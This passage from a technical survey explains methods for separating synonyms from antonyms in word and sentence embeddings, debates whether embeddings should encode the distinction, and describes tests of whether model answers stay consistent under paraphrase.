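ATTRACT-REPEL, which Mrkšić and others introduced in 2017, replaces counter-fitting's fixed distances with comparisons. The program works through the lists in small batches. For a synonym pair l and r, it finds the other word t in the batch that is closest to l, and adds the cost

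max(0, δ + cos(l, t) − cos(l, r))

The cost is zero only if l is closer to its synonym than to t by at least the margin δ. For an antonym pair, t is the word in the batch farthest from l, and the cost is

max(0, δ + cos(l, r) − cos(l, t))

with its own margin δ. The antonym must therefore end up at least as far from l as the most distant word in the batch. The same comparisons apply to r, and a further cost keeps each vector close to its original position.

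*Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* (2017) extends this approach to a third relation, the one between "dog" and "animal". It uses far longer lists than counter-fitting did, with 1,023,082 synonym pairs and 380,873 antonym pairs. The antonym list averages 6.5 antonyms per word, so it probably includes many loose or indirect opposites.

A longer list of synonyms and antonyms covers more words, but ATTRACT-REPEL still leaves the vectors of unlisted words unchanged. Because it doesn't preserve neighbourhoods as counter-fitting does, an unlisted word stays where it was even if all the words around it have moved. To address this, Vulić and others (2018) trained a neural network to predict a listed word's new vector from its old one, then applied the network to the unlisted words.

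### Adding contrast during training

Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, made their change earlier, while computing the embeddings. They began with counts of nearby words and gave more weight to neighbours that distinguish a word from its antonyms. In their example, "conception" helps distinguish "formal" from "informal" because it occurs near "formal" and its synonyms but not near "informal", while "issue" does not help because it occurs near both.

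For a word w and a neighbour f, the weight is

weight(w, f) = average of sim(w, u) − average of sim(w′, v)

where sim is the cosine, u ranges over synonyms of w that occur near f, w′ is an antonym of w, and v ranges over synonyms of w′ that occur near f. For "formal" and "conception", the first average is high and there is nothing to subtract. For "issue", the two averages roughly cancel.

Nguyen and colleagues then added a similar contrast to word2vec's training objective. For each word and context, the objective rewards the word's similarity to synonyms that share the context and penalises its similarity to antonyms that share it. They trained on about 14.5 billion tokens of web text, with 363,309 synonym pairs and 38,423 antonym pairs. Their model scored 0.59 on SimLex-999, compared with 0.38 for ordinary word2vec.

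They also measured the probability that a randomly chosen synonym pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen antonym pair. It rose from 0.64 to 0.90 for adjectives and from 0.65 to 0.81 for verbs, but only from 0.66 to 0.72 for nouns.

The two versions differ in how they handle words with no listed synonyms or antonyms. In the weighted counts, every weight for such a word is zero, so its vector is all zeros and its cosine with any other vector is undefined. The modified word2vec still learns an ordinary vector from the word's contexts, but adds no contrast specific to that word.

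### Separate spaces for the two relations

Ali, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Antonym-Synonym Classification Based on New Sub-space Embeddings*, did not change the original embeddings. They trained two small neural networks to produce two new 60-number vectors for each word. We can call these S(w), used to find synonyms, and A(w), used to find antonyms.

Two words should count as synonyms if S(a) and S(b) are close. For antonyms, Ali and colleagues trained the networks to bring A(a) close to S(b). If A("hot") is close to S("cold"), and S("cold") is close to S("chilly"), then A("hot") is also close to S("chilly"), so the networks can identify "hot" and "chilly" as opposites without training on that pair. Comparing antonyms only within a space of their own would not work, because if "hot" were close to "cold" and "cold" close to "warm", "hot" would also be close to "warm" and would count as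 its antonym.

The cost for synonyms is

Σ max(0, 1 − f(a, b)) + Σ max(0, 1 + f(a′, b′))

where f(a, b) = tanh(S(a) · S(b)), and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The first sum covers the listed synonyms, and the second covers pairs in which a random word has replaced one of the two. The cost for antonyms has the same form with A(a) · S(b) in place of S(a) · S(b). A final classifier combines the resulting scores with the original cosine and a check for prefixes such as "un-".

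The table gives F-scores on a test with equal numbers of synonym and antonym pairs. AntSynNET is an earlier method that uses the phrases connecting two words.

| Method | Adjectives | Verbs | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntSynNET with GloVe | 0.773 | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| Two spaces, GloVe | 0.884 | 0.891 | 0.844 |
| Two spaces, embeddings of Nguyen and colleagues | 0.928 | 0.921 | 0.911 |
| Two spaces, random vectors | 0.698 | 0.771 | 0.702 |

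The scores in the third row may be too high because the embeddings may already have contained some of the test answers. Nguyen and colleagues trained them on pairs from WordNet and Wordnik, an online dictionary, and the test pairs came from the same two sources.

Random vectors contain no information about meaning, and a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 0.667. The higher score for verbs must therefore come from the prefixes or from words that appear in both the training and test pairs. Luisto found that a later classifier did much worse when the training and test pairs shared no words, which suggests that shared words also raised the other scores.

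Ali and colleagues examined 50 of their model's errors and attributed 76% of them to words with several meanings. For example, the test lists "frog" and "English" as antonyms, using "frog" as a slur for a French person, but GloVe's vector for "frog" mainly reflects the animal. Multiple meanings may also explain why the model did worse on common adjectives than on rare ones, with an F-score of 0.820 for the most frequent tenth of adjective pairs and 0.914 for the least frequent tenth.

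Once trained, the networks can handle any word that has an embedding, even one that appears in no list, which is an advantage over counter-fitting. A word without an embedding gets a random vector, so the model must rely almost entirely on the word's prefix.

### Training sentence encoders on negation

Current search systems usually compare whole sentences. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) shows that sentence embeddings can still place opposites closer together than paraphrases. In MPNet, a widely used encoder (a model that turns text into embeddings), "Global warming is real" has a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax" but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real".

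They had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, rewrite about 31,000 sentences. Each sentence received two hedged versions, such as one with "reportedly", and four negated ones. The negations used "not", a word like "no" or "never", a prefix, or an antonym. For "A yellow and black plane is flying", the antonym version was "The yellow plane is grounded". Further training then pulled each sentence towards a hedged version and away from negated ones, using the cost

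−log [e^cos(q, p) / (e^cos(q, p) + Σ e^cos(q, n))]

where q is the original sentence, p is the hedged one and n ranges over negated ones. If we put the global warming sentences into this formula, with "no doubt" as p and "hoax" as n, the cost is about 0.71. After training, the cosines were 0.85 and 0.39, and the cost would be about 0.49.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR: searches with opposite meanings | 8.1 | 40.6 |
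| ExcluIR: searches that exclude something | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Cannot: similarity of sentences with negation | 34.9 | 55.7 |
| M3-Counterfactual: altered medical statements | 16.2 | 47.3 |
| General classification | 65.1 | 69.7 |
| General sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| General clustering | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| General search | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Average of 56 general datasets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

In NevIR, a model must rank the same two documents correctly for two contrasting searches, so random guessing would score 25%. MPNet scored far below that, probably because it tended to rank the same document first both times. After training, it did better than chance but still failed on most items.

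The small fall in the general average includes a loss of more than 7 points in ordinary search, one of the main uses of sentence embeddings. Training on negated sentences seems to be responsible. In a separate comparison on fewer datasets, training only on negated sentences cut the search score from 48.5 to 30.9, while training only on hedged sentences left it almost unchanged.

Truong and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 language model, to say whether two sentences have opposite meanings. Its average on the four negation tests rose from 66.9 to 77.2, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 75.4 to 67.1. Most of the new errors were faulty calculations from correct equations. Training on hedging alone also lowered the GSM8K score, to 71.0, so the loss may come from training a general model on one narrow yes-or-no task rather than from learning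 to recognise opposites.

This method has no fixed list of antonyms, so its coverage depends on which opposites GPT-3.5 produced and how well the encoder generalises from them. The tests do not show how well it covers antonyms, because they mostly measure negation in general and antonyms were only one of the four kinds of training example.

### Filtering out antonyms

A program that only needs to find synonyms can leave the embeddings as they are and check the results with a classifier. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) did this for about 15 million Turkish terms. They objected that counter-fitting depends on large, reliable word lists, which Turkish lacks. Turkish also builds so many forms from each root that no hand-made list could cover them.

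Taking each term's 100 nearest neighbours and keeping those with a cosine similarity above 0.70 gave about 1.3 billion candidate pairs. A classifier then labelled each pair as synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms, which are different members of one category, such as "cat" and "dog". Pairs were kept only if the classifier chose "synonyms" with a confidence above 0.70 and reversing the order of the terms did not change the answer to "antonyms". About 520 million pairs remained.

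| Label | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Antonyms | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Co-hyponyms | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The classifier is good at recognising antonyms, but about a quarter of the pairs it labelled as synonyms in this test had a different label in the data. The confidence threshold should remove some of these mistakes. Still, 520 million pairs among 15 million terms average about 69 synonyms per term, if each pair is counted once. That seems far too many, even allowing for spelling variants and inflected forms.

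The labels are also uncertain. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) report in *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 98.1% of the 843,000 training pairs, for about $65. The scores therefore mostly measure how well the classifier agrees with Gemini. Tosun and colleagues also instructed Gemini to label near-synonyms as co-hyponyms, so the classifier learned a stricter definition of synonymy than many applications need.

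Wrong links can form chains, as when "hot" leads to "spicy" in Turkish, then to "pain", and eventually to "depression". To prevent this, Tosun and colleagues added a term to a group only if it was linked to more than 51% of the members. This produced 2.9 million groups, averaging 4.58 terms each. They report the sizes of the groups and some good examples, but not the proportion of groups that are correct.

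The classifier works on words that appear in no dictionary, which suits the aim of covering millions of terms. But it only receives pairs whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, so the system misses synonyms that fall below that threshold.

### Rewarding synonyms in language models

Language models are usually trained in a way that penalises them for predicting synonyms. If the training text reads "practice the following sun safety tips", the model is rewarded only for predicting "safety", and "protection" counts as a mistake. In *Conceptizer* (2026), Zheng and Shani instead rewarded groups of words with a shared meaning, which they call concepts.

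They built 9,061 concepts from English web text. Two language models and WordNet suggested replacements for a word, and a third model kept those that fitted the sentence without changing its meaning. During training, the probability of a concept c is

P(c) = Σ P(w) / n(w)

where the sum covers the words w in the concept and n(w) is the number of concepts that w belongs to. For example, a small Llama model gave "safety" and "protection" a probability of 0.321 each. "Safety" belongs to 9 concepts and "protection" to 22, so together they contribute 0.321/9 + 0.321/22, or about 0.05, to a concept they share. An added cost then pushes the concept probabilities towards a target based on the synonyms that fit the sentence.

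Zheng and Shani tested nine models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Compared with the same amount of ordinary further training, their method improved scores by 0.5 to 1.9 points on science questions and by 0.5 to 1.0 points on tasks such as recognising sentiment. In the smallest Llama model, the typical probability of a suitable synonym rose from 0.22% to 0.46%. Overall text prediction got worse, with perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) rising from 17.85 to 19.31.

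Synonyms may contribute little to the gains on these tasks. Zheng and Shani also gave the same extra weight to the original word alone, and this worked about as well on the tasks, although it raised the probability of synonyms less.

*Conceptizer* does not specifically penalize antonyms. The model that checks replacements should reject "danger" as a substitute for "safety", but training treats "danger" like any other unrewarded word. The method therefore addresses invariance to synonyms more directly than sensitivity to antonyms.

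Its coverage is also narrow. Names and specialised words such as "insulin" often have no suitable synonym, and a word must be a single token to receive a target. Only 0.15% to 0.24% of positions in the training text met all the conditions. At all other positions, an added penalty kept the model's predictions close to its earlier ones.

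## Whether embeddings should encode the two relations differently

Methods such as counter-fitting treat the closeness of "hot" and "cold" as a fault to correct. The reasoning behind them has two premises:

1. Programs use similarity scores to decide which words or texts can replace one another.
2. Replacing a word with its opposite reverses the message.

If both are true, similarity scores should tell synonyms and antonyms apart.

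This conclusion is about the score, not what the embeddings contain. The invented vectors for "hot" and "cold", (5, 1) and (5, −1), have a cosine of about 0.92, but they still differ in their second numbers, which represent polarity. Most of the disagreement is about whether the cosine should also reflect that difference.

### When a score decides what can replace what

The first premise is true of some programs. Suppose a pharmacy's website saves money by storing its answers and reusing one whenever the embedding of a new question has a high enough cosine similarity to that of an old one. It has stored the answer "No" to "Is it safe to drink alcohol with these tablets?" If someone asks "Is it dangerous to drink alcohol with these tablets?", reusing the "No" could harm them.

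Search engines use similarity differently. Someone who types "Is coffee good for the heart?" may be best served by a page called "Why coffee is bad for the heart", even though the two phrases could never replace each other. The search is an open question, and a page containing the opposite of "good" can answer it. But in the search "hotels that allow dogs", "allow" is a requirement, so the user does not want hotels that ban dogs.

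Question-answering systems often search for passages first and then have a language model read the results. If the question is "Is the bridge open?", the passage "The bridge is closed until Friday" contains the answer, but the search might miss it if the similarity score treated "open" and "closed" as very different. Here the search step needs to match the topic, and the difference between the two words matters only when the language model has to interpret "closed" as "no".

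The second premise also has exceptions. "How hot is the soup?" and "How cold is the soup?" suggest different expectations, but "60 degrees" answers both. Replacing "sold" with "bought" preserves the message if the buyer and seller also swap places. The premise works best for requirements and for yes/no questions like the one about the tablets.

Even when both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the program uses nothing but the similarity score. The system that grouped Turkish synonyms, for example, left the cosines unchanged and used a classifier to remove the antonyms.

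### What one number can express

A single score also gives only one ranking of words, and different uses of the score can require different rankings. If it measures topic, "cold" should be closer to "hot" than "chair" is. If it measures whether one word can replace another without misleading anyone, "chair" should arguably be closer than "cold", because a reader would notice that "chair" was a mistake.

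Pushing opposites apart also limits how close other words can be to both of them. Let h and c be vectors of length 1 for "hot" and "cold", with cosine ρ. Let t be a vector of length 1 for "temperature" that has the same cosine, s, with each. Then

2s = t · h + t · c = t · (h + c) ≤ |h + c| = √(2 + 2ρ)

so s can be at most √((1 + ρ)/2).

| Cosine of "hot" and "cold" | Highest possible cosine of "temperature" with both |
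|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0 |

If "hot" and "cold" point in opposite directions, "temperature" can be equally similar to both only if it is at right angles to both, like an unrelated word. If "hot" and "cold" instead have a cosine of 0, which is the target in counter-fitting, "temperature" can still be fairly similar to both. So this is a good argument against giving antonyms a cosine of −1, but a weaker one against moving them apart at all.

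### Shared properties and human ratings

The main argument for leaving antonyms close together is that they are alike. According to Murphy, they share every relevant property except one, so a measure based on all properties should give them a high similarity score.

Human ratings seem to contradict this, because people asked how similar two opposites are usually give a low number. We can see how much this matters by comparing ConceptNet embeddings, which combine text statistics with hand-collected knowledge about words, with human ratings of verb pairs, using the same correlation as for SimLex-999. We then remove the opposites and near-opposites by hand and repeat the calculation.

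| Set of verb pairs | All pairs | Without antonyms |
|---|---|---|
| SimVerb | 0.572 | 0.675 |
| Verbs from SimLex-999 | 0.533 | 0.706 |
| MultiSimVerb | 0.665 | 0.750 |

Antonyms make up only about a tenth of the pairs, but removing them improves the correlation considerably. The antonym pairs have moderate to high cosines and consistently low human ratings.

One explanation is that the embeddings misrepresent antonyms. Another is that people's judgements depend on context, and in a test of this kind each word is the context for the other. Someone who sees "hot" next to "cold" notices the one respect in which they differ and gives it most of the weight, whereas the cosine is calculated the same way whichever respect matters.

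The invented vectors show how much the weighting could change the result. If we multiply the polarity number by k, "hot" becomes (5, k) and "cold" becomes (5, −k), and their cosine is

(25 − k²) / (25 + k²)

This is 0.92 when k = 1, zero when k = 5 and −0.6 when k = 10. The same two words can look nearly identical or strongly opposed, depending on how much weight we give the difference between them.

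Some evidence supports this explanation. Crutch and colleagues found in 2012 that antonyms looked almost as similar as synonyms when people rated words one feature at a time instead of giving an overall score. Context also helps with verbs that have several meanings. When researchers used ERNIE, a transformer model, to build vectors from dictionary example sentences, the correlation with the SimVerb ratings rose by up to 13 percentage points. But they had removed the antonyms before that test, and they got no useful results when they gave ERNIE both words of an antonym pair together. The claim about context is therefore well supported for ambiguous verbs but still a hypothesis for antonyms.

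A simpler possibility is that raters take "similar" to mean "interchangeable", in which case they would rate antonyms low in any context. One could test this by asking people whether "hot" is more like "cold" or "chair". If most chose "cold", it would be hard to argue that "hot" and "cold" should not have nearby embeddings.

### Whose job entailment is

A more radical defence of ordinary embeddings is that they shouldn't be expected to tell opposites apart. Westera and Boleda (2019), in *Don't Blame Distributional Semantics if it can't do Entailment*, argue this for entailment in general. "Tom is a cat" entails "Tom is an animal" because if the first is true, the second must be too. Their argument also covers opposites, since "The soup is hot" entails that the soup is not cold.

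Westera and Boleda distinguish expression meaning, what words mean outside any particular context, from speaker meaning, what someone means by them on a given occasion. "The red cat is chasing a mouse" usually describes an orange animal, but it could describe a cat that someone has painted red, or even a red car driving behind a motorbike. The expression meaning has to be a starting point for all of these interpretations. Westera and Boleda doubt that any definition could cover every use of a word. A vector computed from all the word's occurrences is a better candidate for expression meaning, because it abstracts over those uses.

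On this view, a sentence has entailments only when we interpret what a speaker means by it. "Jack and Jill got married" normally conveys that they married each other, but the speaker can add "to their respective childhood friends" without contradiction. Whether the sentence entails that Jill is now Jack's wife therefore depends on what the speaker meant.

Westera and Boleda also point out that the vector for "cat" summarises occurrences of the word rather than encounters with cats. Being a cat entails being an animal, but being the word "cat" does not entail being the word "animal". They conclude that adjusting vectors to capture entailment, as *Specialising Word Vectors for Lexical Entailment* does, makes them more useful for a particular task but worse as a model of expression meaning.

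"Hot" and "cold" fit this account quite well. A curry straight from the fridge can be both hot and cold if "hot" means spicy. The exclusion is between two temperatures, so it applies only once we know that the speaker is using "hot" to describe temperature.

However, some exclusions seem to hold almost whatever the speaker has in mind. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, observe that a brown cow is not a green cow because "brown" entails "not green". This doesn't depend on the cow or the speaker. If expression meaning limits what people can reasonably mean by a word, as Westera and Boleda say it does, then this exclusion seems to be part of expression meaning. They also define expression meaning as an abstraction over a word's uses. People regularly use "hot" to deny that something is cold, so an abstraction over all uses of "hot" should preserve that contrast.

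Westera and Boleda could accept this objection and keep most of their position. They say that interpretation starts from the vector, and that the vector supports inferences about how a speaker may use the word. The vector could support these inferences by encoding the contrast in a form that later processing can use. In their example, a network that has to find a described object in a picture looks up the word embeddings and then combines them with the image. This process doesn't require "hot" and "cold" to have a low cosine. The objection shows that exclusion is partly a matter of word meaning, but it gives no reason to push the vectors apart. Luisto's results suggest that some embeddings already contain much of the information about the contrast.

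When embeddings fail a test, it is often unclear whether the embeddings are at fault or our expectations are wrong. Carvalho, Manino and colleagues (2022), in *Montague semantics and modifier consistency measurement in neural language models*, tested whether embeddings of phrases behave like the sets of things the phrases describe. A red car is both a red thing and a car, but a fake wall is not a wall. Across 44,652 phrases, they found no statistically significant difference between kinds of adjective. They leave open whether the models lack something or the theory is wrong about how they should behave.

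One of their tests asks whether a phrase is at least as close to each of its words as the words are to each other. If the vector for "fake wall" is simply the average of a for "fake" and n for "wall", its straight-line distance from a is

|(a + n)/2 − a| = |a − n| / 2

This distance is always half the distance between the two words, so "fake wall" passes as easily as "red car". The cosine distance that Carvalho and colleagues used has the same problem, so they added a second test to control for it.

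### Meaning as inferential role

Some philosophers think the core of a word's meaning is what it excludes. On an inferential-role account, a word gets its meaning from the inferences that connect it to other words. As Fodor and Lepore summarise the view, which they reject, knowing what "dog" means involves knowing that it excludes "cat" and goes together with "animal". The account explains why "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" differ in meaning even though both name Venus. It also implies that a model that draws the same conclusions from "hot" as from "cold" doesn't fully understand either word.

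Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply a version of this account to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models*. They respond to Bender and Koller (2020), who argued that a model trained only on text cannot learn meanings because it never connects words to things. Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that learns to use the word "coconut" by listening to two people's conversation but could not pick out a coconut.

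Piantadosi and Hill reply that reference matters less than this suggests. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be too small to see. It is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. A model that has learned these connections has learned an important part of the meaning. They treat reference as one part of a word's role that matters for some concepts and not for others, and they don't claim that language models fully capture human concepts.

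They think we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to learn what it means by a word, because we can't tell from its design or training text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar position from Pavlick (2023), who argues that we should settle the matter by studying the representations rather than by thought experiments alone.

For opposites, Piantadosi and Hill cite Grand and others (2022), who found that embeddings capture scales such as "small" to "big" and "safe" to "dangerous". A scale is more informative than a high cosine between "small" and "big" because it also puts the words in order. But the order alone doesn't determine which words exclude each other. "Warm" and "hot" occupy different places on a scale, yet soup can be both. To have the right inferential role, "hot" must rule out "cold" but not "warm".

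Piantadosi and Hill give the example of the logical symbol AND, which means "and" only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. AND and OR could have very similar vectors and still produce different results whenever the system used them. By this standard, the cosine similarity between two words' vectors can't show whether a model understands that the words are opposites.

Fodor and Lepore's main objection is that inferential roles don't combine as meanings do. The meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and how they are put together, but what we infer from "brown cow" also depends on what we believe about brown cows. Suppose there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, ten things are both, and nine of those ten are the only dangerous things. Then a cow has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, as does a brown thing, but a brown cow has a 90% chance, which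 nobody could work out from the meanings of the two words.

One could count only some inferences as part of the meaning, such as "brown, so not green" but not "brown cow, so dangerous". This requires distinguishing what is true because of meaning from what is true because of the facts, a distinction that Quine attacked and that Fodor and Lepore also reject. If we instead count every inference, then any two people who disagree about anything mean something different by all their words.

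Antonyms are probably the easiest case for someone who wants to keep the distinction. Speakers agree that "brown" excludes "green" much more readily than they agree on most other inferences. But gradable antonyms such as "small" and "big" exclude each other only within one comparison group.

### Position among other words

Another way to avoid choosing between inferences is to define a word's meaning by its position in a space, where words that are close together have nearly the same meaning. *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (Fodor and Lepore, 1999) criticizes the philosopher Paul Churchland's version of this account, arguing that similarity can't replace sameness. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but "Nixon is dead" isn't true if Nixon is only in a coma. Dogs are similar to cats, but it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

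They trace the problem to a difference between identity and similarity. Similar things are always similar in some respect, and it can matter which, whereas identity needs no such qualification. "Hot" and "cold", for example, are similar in topic but different in polarity. A high cosine indicates that two words are alike but not in what respect, so it can't establish that one may replace the other.

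Fodor and Lepore also asked how anyone could choose the dimensions of the space, or compare a word's positions in two different spaces. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, answer that a word's nearest neighbours matter, not its coordinates. If a word has the same 100 nearest neighbours in two spaces, that is a reason to think both represent it similarly, even if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions. Researchers can also use neighbours to detect changes in polarity. For example, "awful" once meant roughly "impressive" and now means "terrible", and researchers can align embeddings from different periods to check whether its neighbours have changed accordingly.

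This works well for comparing spaces, but it doesn't show in what respect two neighbours are alike. In a symmetrical enough vocabulary, it wouldn't even show which opposite is which. Suppose "hot" is (5, 1), "cold" is (5, −1), "summer" is (3, 1) and "winter" is (3, −1). "Summer" is closer to "hot" than to "cold", as it should be. But if we swap "hot" with "cold" and "summer" with "winter", every cosine stays the same. The distances show that "summer" goes with "hot", but not that either has anything to do with warmth. Real vocabularies are much less symmetrical, so this may rarely cause trouble in practice, but it is the same error as in the classifier with reversed labels.

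Describing words by their features would show directly how antonyms differ. "Hot" and "cold", for example, would share a feature for temperature and differ in another for direction. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) considers whether the features researchers find inside language models support this picture of meaning, in which "king" might combine features like "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod ultimately defends the view that meaning depends on relations between words. The two views needn't conflict for our purposes, because two words can be close overall and still differ in a feature that a program can read.

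### What a search encoder needs

Later layers can often recover distinctions that the cosine between two embeddings misses, but a typical search encoder has no layers that process the query and document together. The system computes a vector for each document in advance and, when a query arrives, ranks the documents by the cosine between their vectors and the query's. The ranking can therefore reflect the difference between "allows dogs" and "bans dogs" only if the cosine does.

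The case for separation is therefore much stronger here than for word embeddings in general, though it still depends on the query. A practical compromise is to use the encoder to find documents on the right topic, then have a second model read the query and each document together and check whether the document meets the query's requirements. This works as long as the encoder returns enough documents to include the right one. Without the second step, as on the pharmacy's website, the encoder has to separate opposites itself, and Truong and colleagues' results suggest that this may make it worse at ordinary search.

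A suitable encoder should also ignore changes that don't matter. In *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026) tested both requirements by inserting either "not" or an article such as "the" (or the Dutch equivalent) at a random place in a sentence. Both insertions add one word, so an encoder that responds to meaning should move the embedding further for "not".

On short Dutch descriptions of skills, the encoder GroNLP behaved as Keuren and colleagues hoped. Its two sets of similarity scores overlapped by only 0.02, where 1 means they are indistinguishable. Embeddings from FastText, an older method, instead changed more when an article was added than when "not" was added. A version of MPNet often produced scores near −1, which Keuren and colleagues attribute to a strong reaction to any added word. This is hard to reconcile with the high cosine that Truong and colleagues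 got from MPNet for two opposite sentences, so the results may depend a good deal on the details of the setup.

Random insertion also produces many ungrammatical sentences, and a misplaced "not" doesn't clearly negate anything. A large movement in the embedding shows that an encoder responds to the word "not", but a test with antonyms would be needed to show that it also responds when "allow" becomes "ban".

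### What a text generator needs

A model that generates text can work well with antonyms close together. In a common design, its last step takes the dot product of its internal state with a vector for each word, and the probability of a word is proportional to e raised to that number. If the state is (a, b), "hot" gets 5a + b and "cold" gets 5a − b, so

P("hot") / P("cold") = e^(5a + b) / e^(5a − b) = e^(2b)

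If b = −2, "cold" is about 55 times as likely as "hot", even though their vectors are very similar. The similarity is also useful because, after "The soup is", a large value of a makes both words much more likely than "chair", and the model can use b to choose between them.

The two vectors must differ, because otherwise the generator would always give both words the same probability. Its layers must also set b correctly from the text. After "The soup had been in the fridge all night, so it was", b should be negative. If the text says that the soup had been on the stove, not in the fridge, b should be positive. A model that responds only to the word "fridge" will get this wrong, however far apart its embeddings for "hot" and "cold" are.

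## Testing whether answers survive synonyms and paraphrases

An invariance test gives a model two wordings with the same meaning and checks whether the answers match.

### From CheckList to BECEL

Ribeiro and others formalised the idea in 2020 with CheckList, a toolkit for testing language software. In 2021, Elazar and others applied it to factual knowledge with ParaRel, a collection of paraphrased fill-in-the-blank queries. For example, a model that completes "The capital of Australia is ___" with "Canberra" should complete "Australia's capital city is ___" the same way. The language models of the time often answered paraphrased queries inconsistently, as Faghih, Cheng and colleagues summarise in *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026).

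Jang and colleagues divided consistency more finely in BECEL, their test set of 2022. Besides semantic and negational consistency, their names for invariance and sensitivity, they tested three further kinds:

- **Symmetric:** swapping two inputs makes no difference. If the model decides that sentence A contradicts sentence B, it should also decide that B contradicts A.
- **Transitive:** decisions carry over along a chain. If "bank" has the same sense in A as in B, and the same sense in B as in C, it has the same sense in A as in C.
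- **Additive:** if the model calls two film reviews positive, it should call the two joined together positive.

The semantic tests used paraphrases from an online rewriting tool. Three people rated how similar each paraphrase was to the original on a scale from 1 to 5, and only those that averaged at least 4 were kept. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, the larger Electra model changed its answer after 6.8% of paraphrases. The larger GPT-2 did so after 23.3%, compared with 12.8% for the smaller GPT-2.

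Models that did well on one kind of consistency did not necessarily do well on others. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 broke the additive rule on at most 0.8% of joined film reviews, but they broke the transitive rule on 46% to 51% of the word-sense items, about the rate expected from guessing.

Wu and Last (2025) tested another kind of chain in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*. They replaced one word in a sentence with its antonym, such as "impossible" with "possible", and checked a model's decisions only against each other. If the model decides that a text entails the original sentence, and that the original sentence contradicts the new one, then to be consistent it must decide that the text contradicts the new sentence. On one standard dataset, four models built for such decisions broke this rule in 26% to 35% of cases.

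### Pairwise agreement

With more than two wordings, we need a way to count. Pairwise agreement is the proportion of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. With n wordings there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

agreement = (pairs with the same answer) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia in four ways:

1. "What is the capital of Australia?" – Canberra
2. "Which city is Australia's capital?" – Canberra
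3. "Name the Australian capital." – Sydney
4. "Australia has its capital in which city?" – Canberra

The four wordings form six pairs. Wordings 1 and 2 agree, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 4. The three pairs that include wording 3 disagree, so agreement is 3/6 = 0.5, even though three of the four answers are right. If the answers had split two and two, agreement would have been 2/6, or 0.33. A model's score on a whole test is its average agreement over all questions.

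Faghih and colleagues use a slightly different formula for disagreement, 1 − ΣP², where P is the share of wordings that get each answer. Here it gives 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.375, which implies an agreement of 0.625. This agreement is higher because the formula also counts each wording as agreeing with itself. Multiplying the disagreement by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of wordings, corrects this and gives 0.375 × 4/3 = 0.5. With nine or ten wordings the correction is small.

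Another common measure is the proportion of questions that get more than one answer, which depends heavily on the number of wordings tested. If each wording has an independent 10% chance of producing "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", two wordings will disagree 18% of the time, but a set of six will contain both answers 47% of the time. Pairwise disagreement is 18% in both cases, so it is the better measure for comparing studies that use different numbers of wordings.

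The result of a test can also depend on whether it compares the answers themselves or the marks they receive. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital under one phrasing of the question and Melbourne under another, its answers differ, but a marker would call both incorrect, so a test that compares marks would record agreement.

Finally, some agreement comes from habit. A judge that says "yes" to 90% of questions at random will give two wordings the same answer 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa removes this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, c, and rescaling the rest:

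kappa = (agreement − c) / (1 − c)

If the judge's actual agreement is 0.90, its kappa is (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18, or about 0.44, which is much less impressive.

### Replacing words with synonyms

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, rewrote three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in two ways. For the first version, the language model Llama-3.3-70B replaced words with synonyms. For the second, a program analysed each sentence's grammar, and the same model then changed the sentence's structure, for example from active to passive, while keeping the words. The researchers tested 23 models, with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, on the original benchmarks and both rewrites.

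MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. In SQuAD, models have to find answers in Wikipedia passages. AMEGA contains open questions about medical cases, and a language model scores the answers against clinical guidelines. The table gives the average loss across the 23 models.

| Benchmark | Measure | Loss with synonyms | Loss with new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
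| MMLU | accuracy, in percentage points | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD | F-score, in points | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA | points out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

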